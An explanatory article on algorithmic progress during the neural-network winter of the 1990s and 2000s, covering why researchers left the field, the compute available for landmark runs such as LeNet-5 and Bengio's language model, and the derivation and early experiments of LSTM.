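# Algorithmic progress during the neural-network winter of the 1990s and 2000s

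## What was the neural-network winter of the 1990s and 2000s?

The neural-network winter was the period from the mid-1990s to about 2010 when neural networks were out of favour in machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from examples. Neural networks had been popular in the early 1990s, and nearly every prominent AI system of the 2020s runs on them, but during the winter most researchers worked on other methods. The few who stayed had small computers, yet several techniques that later became standard date from those years. The period therefore bears on whether methods can keep improving when researchers have little computing power to test them.

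### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a mathematical function made up of many simple units, or neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function $f$. A neuron with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ therefore outputs

$$y = f(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n).$$

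The neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The weights start as random numbers. Training adjusts them until the network's outputs come close to the right answers.

Researchers have used MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, as a common benchmark since the 1990s. A network for MNIST typically has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image, and ten outputs, one for each digit.

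There is a crude way to train such a network, which Geoffrey Hinton, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of lecture slides, describes before the practical one. Pick one weight, change it slightly, run the network on some examples and keep the change if the results improve. This works, but a network with 100,000 weights needs 100,000 such trials to try each weight once. It is far quicker to calculate the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the network's error $E$ changes as that weight changes. Training then moves every weight a small step downhill:

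$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

Backpropagation is the method that computes all these slopes in a single backward sweep. It begins at the outputs, where the effect of each neuron on the error is easy to work out, and then uses the chain rule of calculus to go back one layer at a time. Write $a_j$ for the weighted sum that enters neuron $j$, and $\delta_j$ for the slope of the error with respect to that sum. If the neurons $k$ in the layer above already have their $\delta_k$, then

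$$\delta_j = f'(a_j) \sum_k w_{kj}\, \delta_k,$$

and the slope for the weight between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ is $\delta_j$ times the output of neuron $i$. The sweep costs roughly twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, however many weights there are. David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986. The general algorithm is older: Jürgen Schmidhuber (2022), in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, credits Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing it in 1970 and Paul Werbos with proposing it for neural networks in 1982.

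In a feedforward network, signals travel only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, so its state at one moment feeds into its state at the next. This gives it a memory, which is useful for speech or text. The loops also make training harder, because backpropagation has to go back through every time step as if each were another layer. For training, a sequence of 1,000 steps is therefore as deep as a feedforward network with 1,000 layers.

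A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s counts operations per second. Training compute is the total FLOP needed to train a model once. A small MNIST network with 784 inputs, one intermediate layer of 100 neurons and ten outputs has about 79,000 weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition in the forward sweep, so one image takes about 160,000 FLOP, or 480,000 with the backward sweep. Twenty passes through the 60,000 training images take about $6 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP. Experimental compute is all the computing that researchers use to try out ideas, including failed runs. Someone who trains thirty versions of this network to find a good one uses thirty times the training compute of a single version. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that yields better results from the same compute, or the same results from less.

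### When the winter began and ended

The neural-network winter is distinct from the "AI winter" of the late 1980s, which followed the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that applied rules written by specialists in fields such as medicine or law. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, these systems required specialized hardware and could not compete with the cheap desktop computers then coming into use. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*.

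Neural networks were gaining favor as expert systems declined. In 1994 David Brée, who headed the AI group at Manchester University, described AI as mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three areas of success, the most recent being neural networks. A year later, a new textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which soon became the standard one, devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks.

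Yann LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, writes that the winter began in the mid-1990s and lasted more than a decade. He counts it as the second neural-network winter, after the one that followed Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's critical book *Perceptrons* in 1969. Neural networks fell out of favor in research, but much less so in practical use. LeCun reports that by the late 1990s, a system from his team at AT&T was reading between 10% and 20% of all bank cheques in the United States.

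The end is harder to date, because interest in neural networks returned at different times in different fields. Scientific American's *Springtime for AI* dates the change in outlook from 2005. LeCun says that enough researchers were interested again by 2007. But Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes an AI course its writer took at Princeton in autumn 2008, which left the impression that neural networks were "a backwater". Speech recognition began to adopt them in about 2009, but most of computer vision did not until a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. "About 2010" is a reasonable midpoint.

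### How far neural networks fell from favour

The best-known evidence comes from the field's leading conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, then known as NIPS. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, a 2003 paper by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, said that neural networks had been "extremely popular in the early 1990s" but had lost favour over the previous five years. It also reported that in 2000 the conference's organizers had pointed out that having the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Support vector machines (a rival method that separates classes by the boundary with the widest margin), Bayesian networks and variational methods were all positively correlated with it.

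The remark is second-hand, and Simard and colleagues give no figure for the correlation. A computer-vision researcher who introduced the 2012 ImageNet paper in Communications of the ACM remembered the same thing as an "inside joke". Even a strong correlation would not by itself show that reviewers were prejudiced, since the neural-network submissions of 2000 may have been weaker.

Yoshua Bengio, who ran one of the laboratories that kept working on neural networks, thought reviewers were prejudiced against the subject. In Deep Dojo's *Firsthand History of Deep Learning*, he recalls that he "had to twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject, and he says this happened quite a bit, "for all the wrong reasons". Bengio had a stake in the matter, but his students'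 kind of fear would have reduced the number of researchers in the field whether or not the reviewers were fair.

Good results did little to change opinion. The same 2003 paper reported an error of 0.4% on MNIST with a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. This was the best result on MNIST that Simard and colleagues knew of. Computer-vision researchers most needed persuading, but they regarded MNIST as a toy dataset, so the result did not impress them much.

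### Why researchers gave up on them

LeCun's explanation is mainly about resources, beginning with slow computers. Most machine-learning research was done on Unix workstations that typically ran at about 10 million FLOP/s. At that speed, the small MNIST network described above would take about 16 hours to train, and thirty versions of it would take nearly three weeks. LeCun recalls that even a simple convolutional network for handwriting could take weeks to train.

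Data was also scarce. Neural networks needed a lot of it, and before the internet, collecting a large labelled dataset was worth the cost for only a few tasks, such as handwriting and speech recognition.

His other two reasons concern software. Researchers had to write their own programs for building and training networks, and many institutions were reluctant to release code. LeCun and Léon Bottou started writing such a program, SN, in 1987, with its own dialect of the Lisp programming language. SN became open source only in 2002. By then, LeCun says, few people were interested in neural networks.

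LeCun wrote this long afterwards, in a paper for chip designers about how hardware and software influence research. At least the software part has earlier support. In 2003, Simard and colleagues observed that convolutional networks had been around for years without becoming popular among engineers, and they blamed the difficulty of programming them.

The rival explanation is that the methods were inadequate. Schmidhuber calls the central difficulty the "Fundamental Deep Learning Problem", which his student Sepp Hochreiter identified in a 1991 thesis. During backpropagation in a typical deep or recurrent network, the error signal either shrinks rapidly, which is known as the vanishing gradient, or grows out of bounds. If each layer halves the signal, about a millionth of it is left after twenty layers, and the early layers learn almost nothing. A faster computer finishes the same calculation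 sooner but does not by itself change how much the signal shrinks or grows.

Hinton says that in the 1990s other machine-learning methods worked better on datasets of modest size. The computer-vision researcher in Communications of the ACM, who describes himself as one of the sceptics, says that those who persisted put much of their effort into unsupervised techniques (learning from unlabelled data), which brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. On this account, most researchers left for the sensible reason that the alternatives were better at the time.

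The two explanations are hard to separate because some of the evidence fits both. Hinton's remark about modest datasets could describe a weakness in the methods or a shortage of data. The reputation for "arcane black magic" that, according to Simard and colleagues, had slowed research could likewise reflect the methods or the slow computers of the time. They set their MNIST record without the usual tricks, and they suspected that some of those tricks had only ever been ways of coping with slow machines.

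Running the old method on newer hardware helps show whether the method or a lack of computing power was to blame. Schmidhuber's group did roughly this in 2010, when it trained deep feedforward networks with plain backpropagation on graphics processors and set a new record on MNIST. For feedforward networks of that depth, a lack of computing power seems to have been a large part of the trouble. The result does not carry over to recurrent networks on long sequences, where a signal that halves at each of a thousand steps effectively disappears. The case for blaming the method is much stronger there. LeCun also lists "improved methods" among four causes of the later revival, with larger datasets, cheap graphics processors and open-source software.

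### The groups that carried on

Neural-network research continued mainly in four groups: Hinton's in Toronto, Bengio's in Montreal, Schmidhuber's in Lugano, Switzerland, and LeCun's, first at AT&T and then at New York University. Schmidhuber's group developed its recurrent networks partly with Swiss grants. The other three worked together through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a publicly and privately funded research organization.

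Hinton had belonged to CIFAR's first programme, on AI and robotics, since 1987. According to CIFAR's *Our Story*, he approached the institute with a new proposal in the early 2000s. Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others won approval in 2004 for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, according to Sandusky (2024) in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*. LeCun remembers the effort starting around 2003, but he is probably referring to the work that led up to the programme. Hinton ran it for ten years. Its name did not mention neural networks, and its stated aim was to learn how the brain interprets visual information and to build machines that learn in similar ways.

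The programme was small. Its first summer school, in Toronto in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants. LeCun says the money went into research projects, workshops and summer schools, with the goal of reviving interest in neural networks among machine-learning researchers. He does not mention any large computing facility. By his description, the programme mainly gave its members contact with one another and a supply of students. By 2007, new results on training networks one layer at a time had attracted enough outsiders for the subject to take on a new name, deep learning.

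### What the period might prove

One reading of these years is that ideas advance well with little compute. Schmidhuber traces much of modern deep learning to work his group did in 1990 and 1991, on computers that he estimates were about a million times slower per dollar than those of 2022. He reports that by 1993 one of his recurrent systems could solve tasks requiring more than 1,000 successive computational stages. He is promoting his own team's work and acknowledges the apparent conflict of interest, but a dispute over credit would not change how old the ideas are.

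The opposite reading is that ideas stall without compute. LeCun argues that hardware and software tools "both motivate and limit" the ideas that researchers will imagine and allow themselves to pursue. His example is backpropagation, which requires neurons with continuous outputs and therefore many multiplications. These were impractical until workstations could do about a million multiply-and-add operations per second, which he says is one reason the method did not emerge until the late 1980s. Schmidhuber dates the method's first publication to 1970 and the experimental demonstration of its usefulness to the mid-1980s, after computing had become about 1,000 times cheaper.

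How much progress was made during the winter depends largely on whether "progress" means having an idea or showing that it works well enough for other people to adopt it. Schmidhuber writes that the recent breakthroughs of these old algorithms "would have been impossible" without better hardware. Computing power also grew during the winter. Simard and colleagues noted in 2003 that hardware had become about thirty times faster in eight years. The researchers who kept working on neural networks had little compute, but they had more of it every year, and it is an open question how far they would have got if hardware had stopped improving after 1995.

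## How much computing power did researchers have, and was it growing?

Hardware kept improving after 1995, and the compute used for a notable training run seems to have doubled roughly every 20 months during the neural-network winter. Any lesson from the period is therefore about research with a small but growing supply of compute, and applies only indirectly to research with a fixed supply.

LeCun puts the speed of a typical research workstation at about 10 million FLOP/s, or about $3 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP over a year of continuous use. He doesn't say which year the figure applies to, though, and workstations became much faster during the 1990s. Two networks that his group at AT&T built in 1989 and 1998 show how much faster.

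### Two digit networks, nine years apart

In 1989 the group trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Running it on one image took about 64,000 multiply-adds. With the backward sweep included, training took about 6 FLOP for each of them. The group made 23 passes through 7,291 images, which comes to 167,693 presentations:

$$64{,}000 \times 167{,}693 \times 6 \approx 6.4 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP}.$$

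LeNet-5, a successor from 1998, had 345,308 connections, each needing one multiply-add per image. This time the group made 20 passes through the 60,000 training images of MNIST:

$$345{,}308 \times 60{,}000 \times 20 \times 6 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP}.$$

LeNet-5 therefore used about 39 times the compute of the 1989 network. That is 5.3 doublings in nine years, or one about every 20 months.

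The calculation treats every connection as one multiply-add, ignores smaller costs such as the neurons' non-linear functions, and counts only one training run per network. It also includes all 20 passes, although LeNet-5's error on the test images levelled off after about ten. Stopping there would have halved its compute and lengthened the doubling time to about 25 months.

At LeCun's figure of 10 million FLOP/s, LeNet-5 would take about 69 hours to train, or nearly three days. The actual run took two to three days of processor time on a Silicon Graphics server, so the figure fits the end of the decade well, but it is much too high for the beginning. The 1989 network also took three days to train, on a Sun workstation, which implies a speed of only about 250,000 FLOP/s. LeNet-5 would have taken nearly four months on that Sun, which may be why LeCun remembers simple convolutional networks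 taking weeks to train.

Both runs took about three days, so the group evidently used its faster hardware to train a larger network on more data rather than to finish sooner. Compute per run grew about fortyfold between 1989 and 1998, but one machine running continuously could still complete only about 120 full-size experiments a year.

### The trend across the field

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. Across the 19 systems from 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29 months. These rates imply growth of about 2,500 times over 20 years, with a range of 300 to 18,000, and between 70 and 1,500 times over the roughly 15 years of the winter.

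The range is wide because the data cover only 19 systems over nearly six decades, and a few years of slow growth in the late 1990s could easily go unnoticed. Still, other evidence supports the trend. Simard and colleagues remarked in 2003 that hardware had become about thirty times faster in eight years, which is a doubling about every 20 months. The trend line also comes close to the two digit networks, giving about $5 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP for 1989 and $2 \times 10^{12}$ for 1998. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the two networks are well known and may well be among the 19 systems.

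After 2010, compute for a notable system grew by a factor of about 4 a year, up from about 1.5, and the doubling time fell to about six months. By 2022 the trend for the largest models had reached $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, about 300 billion times as much as LeNet-5 used in 1998. Researchers in 1998 still had far more compute than those in 1989.

Compute can grow without more spending if computing gets cheaper. Sevilla and colleagues note that the trend before 2010 roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If computing per dollar improved at that pace, the budget for a run would have had to rise only about 2.4 times in 20 years for training compute to double every 21 months. At the slow end of the range, a doubling every 29 months, budgets would have fallen. Cheaper computing could therefore account for nearly all the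 growth during the winter, but not for a doubling every six months after 2010.

None of these figures measures experimental compute, which also depends on how many people are running experiments. Many researchers stopped working on neural networks during the winter, so the field's experimental compute may well have grown more slowly than compute per run, and in principle could have shrunk for a while.

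### AT&T's neural chips

A few groups had machines much more powerful than an ordinary workstation. AT&T built chips designed for neural networks. Its researchers began in 1986 with a 12-by-12 grid of resistors with fixed weights. By the early 1990s they had two much more capable chips, Net32k and ANNA. Net32k had 256 neurons with 128 weights each, restricted every weight to −1, 0 or +1, and could process 320 billion connections per second. ANNA held 4,096 weights at a time, with 6 bits of precision (64 possible values), and could process 4 billion connections per second. According to LeCun, ANNA ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, about 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time.

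Complete systems were much slower than the chip's peak speed. *A Neurocomputer Board Based on the ANNA Neural Network Chip* (Sackinger, Boser and Jackel) describes a board that combined ANNA with a digital signal processor, a conventional chip for fast arithmetic. The board processed between 30 million and 400 million connections per second, depending on the task. This was 10 to 100 times faster than the signal processor alone, but the board could not move data in and out of memory fast enough to keep ANNA running at full speed. *Application of the ANNA neural network chip to high-speed character recognition* (Sackinger, Boser and colleagues, 1992) reports a digit-recognition network with 136,000 connections that read 1,000 characters per second, which is 136 million connections per second, or about 3% of ANNA's peak.

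The chip's low precision raised the digit recognizer's error rate from 4.9% to 5.3%, and retraining brought it back to 4.9%. In practical use, the share of digits the system must leave unclassified to keep errors down to 1% matters more. That share rose from 9.1% in full precision to 13.5% on the chip, and retraining only reduced it to 11.5%.

ANNA sped up running networks but not training them, since learning algorithms ran on the board's signal processor. The 500-fold speed-up therefore helped with reading envelopes but added little to the compute available for trying new methods.

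AT&T nearly used both chips commercially, on postal envelopes and bank cheques, but eventually chose software running on floating-point signal processors. Only two years after ANNA, general-purpose reconfigurable chips could run convolutional networks just as fast. LeCun concludes that a system's overall performance matters much more than raw speed, and that exotic technology is hard to bring to market.

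### The speech networks at Berkeley

The International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley used special-purpose hardware for training. Its speech group worked with Cambridge and Sheffield on a system for transcribing American broadcast news. The Berkeley network took in nine successive slices of sound and estimated the probability of each of 54 speech sounds. Other software then searched for the most likely words. The network was simple, with only one layer of neurons (a "hidden layer") between the inputs and the outputs.

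Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, studied how error depended on network size, amount of data and training time. They trained a network for every combination of four sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden neurons, and four amounts of speech, from about 9 to 74 hours. The computation needed for one pass through the data is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the amount of data, so with equal numbers of passes, all 16 runs together would take only about 3.5 times as much computation as the largest run.

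Larger networks trained on more data did better across the whole range. In *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News*, Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000) write that this persuaded the group to double the network's size once more, to 8,000 hidden neurons and about 2.5 million weights. Training it on 142 hours of speech took 21 days and about $10^{15}$ weight updates. At 6 operations per update, the total was about $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations, roughly 2,400 times the compute used to train LeNet-5, which dates from the same year.

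Ellis (1998) presented the following results at a project meeting in December. Word error is the percentage of words the system got wrong, and the last column is for the Berkeley network combined with a recurrent network from Cambridge.

| Hidden neurons | Speech for training | Training time | Word error | Word error, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
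| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The largest of these networks required about 15 times as much computation per pass through the data as the smallest, and its own error was 18% lower. At that rate, halving the error would take more than 10,000 times the computation. This probably still overstates the benefit of scale, because the group was also improving the labels that mark which sound occurs when, and the largest network had the best labels. An earlier round of relabelling had reduced the error from 39.4% to 38.6% with the network size and the data unchanged.

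Ellis and Morgan concluded that more data and more weights both helped, but that doubling the two together had diminishing returns for the largest systems. The table seems to show the opposite, since the largest gain comes at the last step, but the better labels could account for that. They also found that, for a limited training time, the best ratio was about 25 training examples per weight, counting each slice of sound as one example. The 8,000-neuron network had about 32 million examples for its 2.5 million weights, or roughly 13 per weight. By that rule, a smaller network might have been a better use of the 21 days, although the best ratio could differ for the sound features used in that run.

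The Berkeley work also provides rare evidence of how much computing went into experiments. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) describes six months of work with "scores of trainings" and hundreds of test runs. The group varied the size of the network, the sound features, the labels, the pronunciation dictionary and much else. The 21-day run took the most computation of any single run, but it built on a long series of smaller ones.

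In the official 1998 evaluation, the system got 21.7% and 20.0% of words wrong on the two test sets, against 13.8% and 12.4% for the best entries. The systems differed in many other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of neural networks with the alternatives, but it suggests that having a lot of compute for the time was not enough to match the best entries.

Memory was a hardware limit too. Robinson and colleagues trained their recurrent networks on an array of 28 signal processors, each capable of 33 million FLOP/s. The array's peak speed was about 90 times that of LeCun's typical workstation, but its limited memory kept the networks to 256 feedback neurons and about 80,000 weights.

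### A language model on 40 processors

By 2003 a university group could assemble a comparable amount of compute from ordinary PC processors. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained a network to predict the next word of a text from the previous five. The standard method at the time, the n-gram model, relied on counts of short word sequences in the training text and had trouble with sequences that did not appear there. The Montreal network instead learned a list of 100 numbers for each word. Words that play similar roles, such as "cat" and "dog", should end up with similar lists, so a sentence about one also informs predictions about the other.

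The method was expensive because the network had to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary of 17,964 at every step. Each output depended on 500 numbers from the five previous words and on 60 hidden neurons. That gives about 10 million multiply-adds per prediction, nearly all of them in the output layer. The group made five passes through 14 million words of Associated Press news:

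$$10^7 \times 1.4 \times 10^7 \times 5 \times 6 \approx 4 \times 10^{15} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Bengio and colleagues' run took about three weeks on 40 processors and would have taken more than two years on one. They divided the output words among the processors, which exchanged only a few totals for each example. Communication took one-fifteenth of the time.

| Training run | Machine | Time | Estimated compute |
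|---|---|---|---|
| Zip-code network, 1989 | Sun workstation | 3 days | $6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP |
| LeNet-5, 1998 | One processor of a Silicon Graphics server | 2–3 days | $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP |
| Berkeley speech network, 1998 | Special-purpose hardware | 21 days | $6 \times 10^{15}$ operations |
| Montreal language model, 2003 | 40 PC processors | 3 weeks | $4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP |

The language model used about 300 times as much compute as the trend line of Sevilla and colleagues gives for 2003, and the Berkeley network used about 3,000 times as much as the line gives for 1998. A determined group could therefore muster far more compute than a typical landmark system used. Such groups used more or different hardware and waited longer for results, rather than simply buying the latest workstation.

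The gain from all this compute was modest. Researchers measure language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On the news text, the network combined with a simple n-gram model reached a perplexity of 109, compared with 117 for the best n-gram model alone. Some of that gain may come from the combination, since Bengio and colleagues found that mixing the two kinds of model always helped. On a smaller collection of about a million words, the network alone reached 268, compared with 312 for the best n-gram model, and the best mixture reached 252.

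Compute also limited how thoroughly the group could explore the method. The group stopped the news run after five passes, with no sign that further training had begun to worsen predictions on new text (overfitting), so more passes might well have improved the model. It had chosen the initial size of its training steps after a few trials on a tiny dataset.

The amount of computation required also gave the group a reason to look for a faster algorithm. Bengio and a colleague, Jean-Sébastien Senécal, developed a way to train a variant of the network on a sample of the possible next words instead of all of them, which made training 100 times faster. At one doubling every 20 months, hardware would have taken about 11 years to produce the same speed-up. The method addressed one bottleneck, the huge output layer, so it would not have helped a digit-recognition network with ten outputs.

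## How did LSTM networks learn to remember over long sequences?

Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a recurrent network whose gated cells preserve information over many time steps. In *Long Short-Term Memory*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) derived a remedy for vanishing gradients from the mathematical analysis in Hochreiter's 1991 thesis. They needed little computing to test it, using networks as small as 93 weights.

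### Why the error signal vanishes

When each time step counts as a layer, the backpropagation formula gives the error signal of neuron $j$ at time $t$ from the signals one step later:

$$\delta_j(t) = f'(a_j(t)) \sum_k w_{kj}\, \delta_k(t+1).$$

Consider a single neuron whose only connection runs back to itself, with weight $w$. Each step back in time multiplies the error signal by $w$ and by the slope of the neuron's function $f$. After $q$ steps,

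$$\delta(t-q) = \delta(t) \prod_{m=1}^{q} w\, f'(a(t-m)).$$

Recurrent networks of the time commonly used the logistic function, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25. With a weight of 1, an error signal passed back through ten steps therefore keeps at most $0.25^{10}$ of its size, or about one millionth. After a hundred steps, it keeps at most about $6 \times 10^{-61}$.

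Larger weights usually don't stop the error signal from shrinking. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but a large weight usually pushes the neuron's total input far from zero, where the logistic curve is almost flat, and the slope then shrinks faster than the weight grows. Larger training steps don't help either, because they magnify the corrections for recent and distant events equally, so the recent ones still dominate.

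In a network of $n$ neurons the signal can travel between two neurons by many routes, and their contributions add up. They can also cancel, because weights may be positive or negative. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber show that if no weight is larger in size than $w_{\max}$, the signal after $q$ steps shrinks to at most

$$n \left( \frac{n\, w_{\max}}{4} \right)^{q}$$

times its original size. Exponential decay is certain whenever $w_{\max}$ is below $4/n$, which is 0.04 for 100 neurons. This is a worst-case bound, so the signal can vanish with larger weights too.

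If the factor at each step is greater than 1, the signal explodes instead and the weights may oscillate. This problem turned out to be easier to fix: Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, point out that it is enough to shrink the gradient whenever it exceeds a set size. Rescaling does not fix vanishing, because the gradient as a whole is not small. The part due to recent events has a normal size and swamps the part due to distant ones, so the network keeps learning only short-range patterns.

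Hochreiter's thesis also included simulations confirming that large weights tend to come with small slopes. But the diagnosis itself is algebraic and applies to a network of any size.

### A cell that holds its error constant

By the same formula, the signal keeps its size if $w f'(a) = 1$ at every step, whatever the value of $a$. The slope of $f$ must then be the same everywhere, so $f$ has to be a straight line. The simplest choice is $f(x) = x$ with a self-connection fixed at 1.0. A neuron like this copies its value from one step to the next, and error signals pass back through it unchanged over any number of steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called it the "constant error carrousel".

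The carousel is hard to train by itself because each of its other connections has to meet two conflicting requirements. Suppose the network must store a symbol at step 5 and use it at step 100. The incoming weight has to be large enough to store the symbol but small enough to keep out the next 95 symbols, so training pushes it both up and down. The outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value at step 100 but, until then, not disturb neurons that are already giving correct answers. Both conflicts get worse as the delay grows.

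The LSTM cell uses gates to control access to its memory unit, called the constant error carousel. A gate is a logistic neuron whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies another signal. The input gate controls what enters the carousel, and the output gate controls what the rest of the network receives from it. Each gate has its own learned weights, so it can open for one input and close for another.

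Let $x_t$ be the input at time $t$ and $y_{t-1}$ the outputs of the cells one step earlier. Leaving out some extra connections among the gates, the equations are

$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i y_{t-1} + b_i) \quad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o y_{t-1} + b_o) \quad \text{(output gate)}$$

$$z_t = g(W_z x_t + R_z y_{t-1} + b_z) \quad \text{(candidate value)}$$

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + i_t z_t \quad \text{(state)}$$

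$$y_t = o_t\, h(s_t) \quad \text{(output)}$$

The $W$ and $R$ terms are weights, the $b$ terms are biases (constants that the network also learns), and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The functions $g$ and $h$ are S-shaped; $g$ keeps values between −2 and 2, and $h$ keeps them between −1 and 1.

In the example, the input gate opens at step 5 and the state becomes, say, 0.9. Both gates then stay shut, so the state remains 0.9 and the cell outputs nothing. At step 100 the output gate opens and the cell outputs $h(0.9)$, about 0.42. During training, the error signal follows the same path backward. The output gate and the slope of $h$ scale it as it enters the cell, it stays unchanged through the 95 steps in between, and the input gate and the slope of $g$ scale it as it leaves.

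This guarantee depends on a shortcut in the training algorithm, which discards error signals once they have left the cell and adjusted its incoming weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried a few runs without the shortcut and found no significant difference, since signals outside the cell soon vanish anyway.

The shortcut also suited small computers because its memory use, unlike that of ordinary backpropagation through time, did not grow with the length of the sequence. In both methods, the work per time step was proportional to the number of weights. The gates could increase that number up to ninefold in a fully connected network, because three units replaced each ordinary neuron.

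### The experiments of 1997

All the tests used artificial sequences. The table lists the main ones, with the average number of training sequences that LSTM needed. The delay is the shortest gap between when the network receives the information and when it must use it.

| Task | Delay (steps) | Weights | Training sequences | Other methods tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict strings from a small artificial grammar | 9 | 264–276 | 8,440–39,740 | Best rival with a stated rate succeeded in 50% of runs |
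| Recall the first symbol of a fixed sequence | 100 | 10,504 | 5,040 | 33% for one, 0% for two |
| Recall a symbol after random distractors | 1,000 | 6,064 | 49,000 | None |
| Add two marked numbers | 500 | 93 | 853,000 | None |
| Multiply two marked numbers | 50 | 93 | 1,273,000 | None |
| Identify the order of three symbols | 24 | 308 | 571,100 | None |

The first task was a popular benchmark with delays short enough that older methods might solve it. LSTM failed in only two of 150 runs.

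The second task tests the 1991 analysis most directly. The network saw two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. Within each sequence these two symbols matched, so the network had to remember the first to predict the last. With a delay of four steps, real-time recurrent learning, an older method that computes the gradient as the sequence unfolds, succeeded in 78% of runs at best. With ten steps it never succeeded, even after five million sequences. With 100 steps, backpropagation through time also failed in every run, while LSTM succeeded in all 18.

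The only competing method that worked at 100 steps was Schmidhuber's earlier neural sequence chunker, which compresses the predictable parts of a sequence. It succeeded in a third of runs. When random symbols replaced the predictable middle of the sequence, the chunker failed completely, but LSTM still succeeded in every run and needed only slightly more training, 5,680 sequences instead of 5,040.

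Longer delays added little to the training LSTM needed. On the task with random distractors, it needed 30,000 training sequences for a delay of 50 steps and 49,000 for a delay of 1,000. The increase was this small only when the number of different distractor symbols grew with the delay. With 50 distractor symbols and a delay of 1,000, each symbol appeared about 20 times per sequence, and LSTM needed 203,000 sequences.

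The networks were tiny, but the long sequences made training less trivial than the weight counts suggest. On the hardest version of the adding task, the network read about 1,050 pairs of numbers per sequence. At 6 FLOP per weight per step, one run took roughly

$$93 \times 1{,}050 \times 853{,}000 \times 6 \approx 5 \times 10^{11} \text{ FLOP}.$$

That is about a fifth of what LeNet-5 used a year later, and would have taken 14 hours on the workstation LeCun calls typical. The average in the table is over ten such runs, which would have taken about six days.

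The comparisons with other methods are less thorough than the success rates suggest. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber took the rival results for the grammar task from earlier papers. They left the older gradient methods out of the harder tests because those methods had already failed with delays of ten steps. Leaving them out was reasonable given the analysis, but most of the table therefore shows only that LSTM could do the task.

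Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that some benchmarks were easy. Choosing all the weights at random until a network worked solved several published "long delay" problems faster than the methods proposed for them. On one problem, guessing also beat LSTM. They therefore concentrated on tasks that needed many weights or very precise ones. They also acknowledged that the adding task might favour a cell that works by adding, so they included a multiplication task.

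The version of LSTM with the shortcut could not easily learn to tell whether two widely separated inputs were the same or different, because remembering only one of them does not reduce the error. Like other gradient methods, LSTM also could not reliably distinguish an event 99 steps ago from one 100 steps ago.

These small experiments could not show whether LSTM would work on speech or text, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber left to future work. But they were enough to test whether LSTM fixed the fault it was designed for, because that fault depends on the length of the delay, and a network with 93 weights can be tested on a delay of 500 steps as easily as a large one.

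### Learning to forget

The 1997 cell could add to its state but had no way to clear it, and in most of the experiments the program reset the network to zero after each sequence. A continuous stream of speech or text has no clear points at which to do this. Without a reset, the state can keep growing until it reaches the flat part of $h$, where the cell's output sticks near 1 or −1 and the slope of $h$ is almost zero. The small slope blocks the error signal, so the gradient vanishes again, though for a different reason.

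Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that standard LSTM beat other recurrent methods on several benchmarks but failed on continual versions of them, as did all the other methods. They added a third gate, the forget gate:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f y_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad s_t = f_t\, s_{t-1} + i_t z_t.$$

The cell behaves as it did in 1997 when $f_t$ is 1 and discards its old state when $f_t$ is 0. With this change, LSTM solved the continual problems easily.

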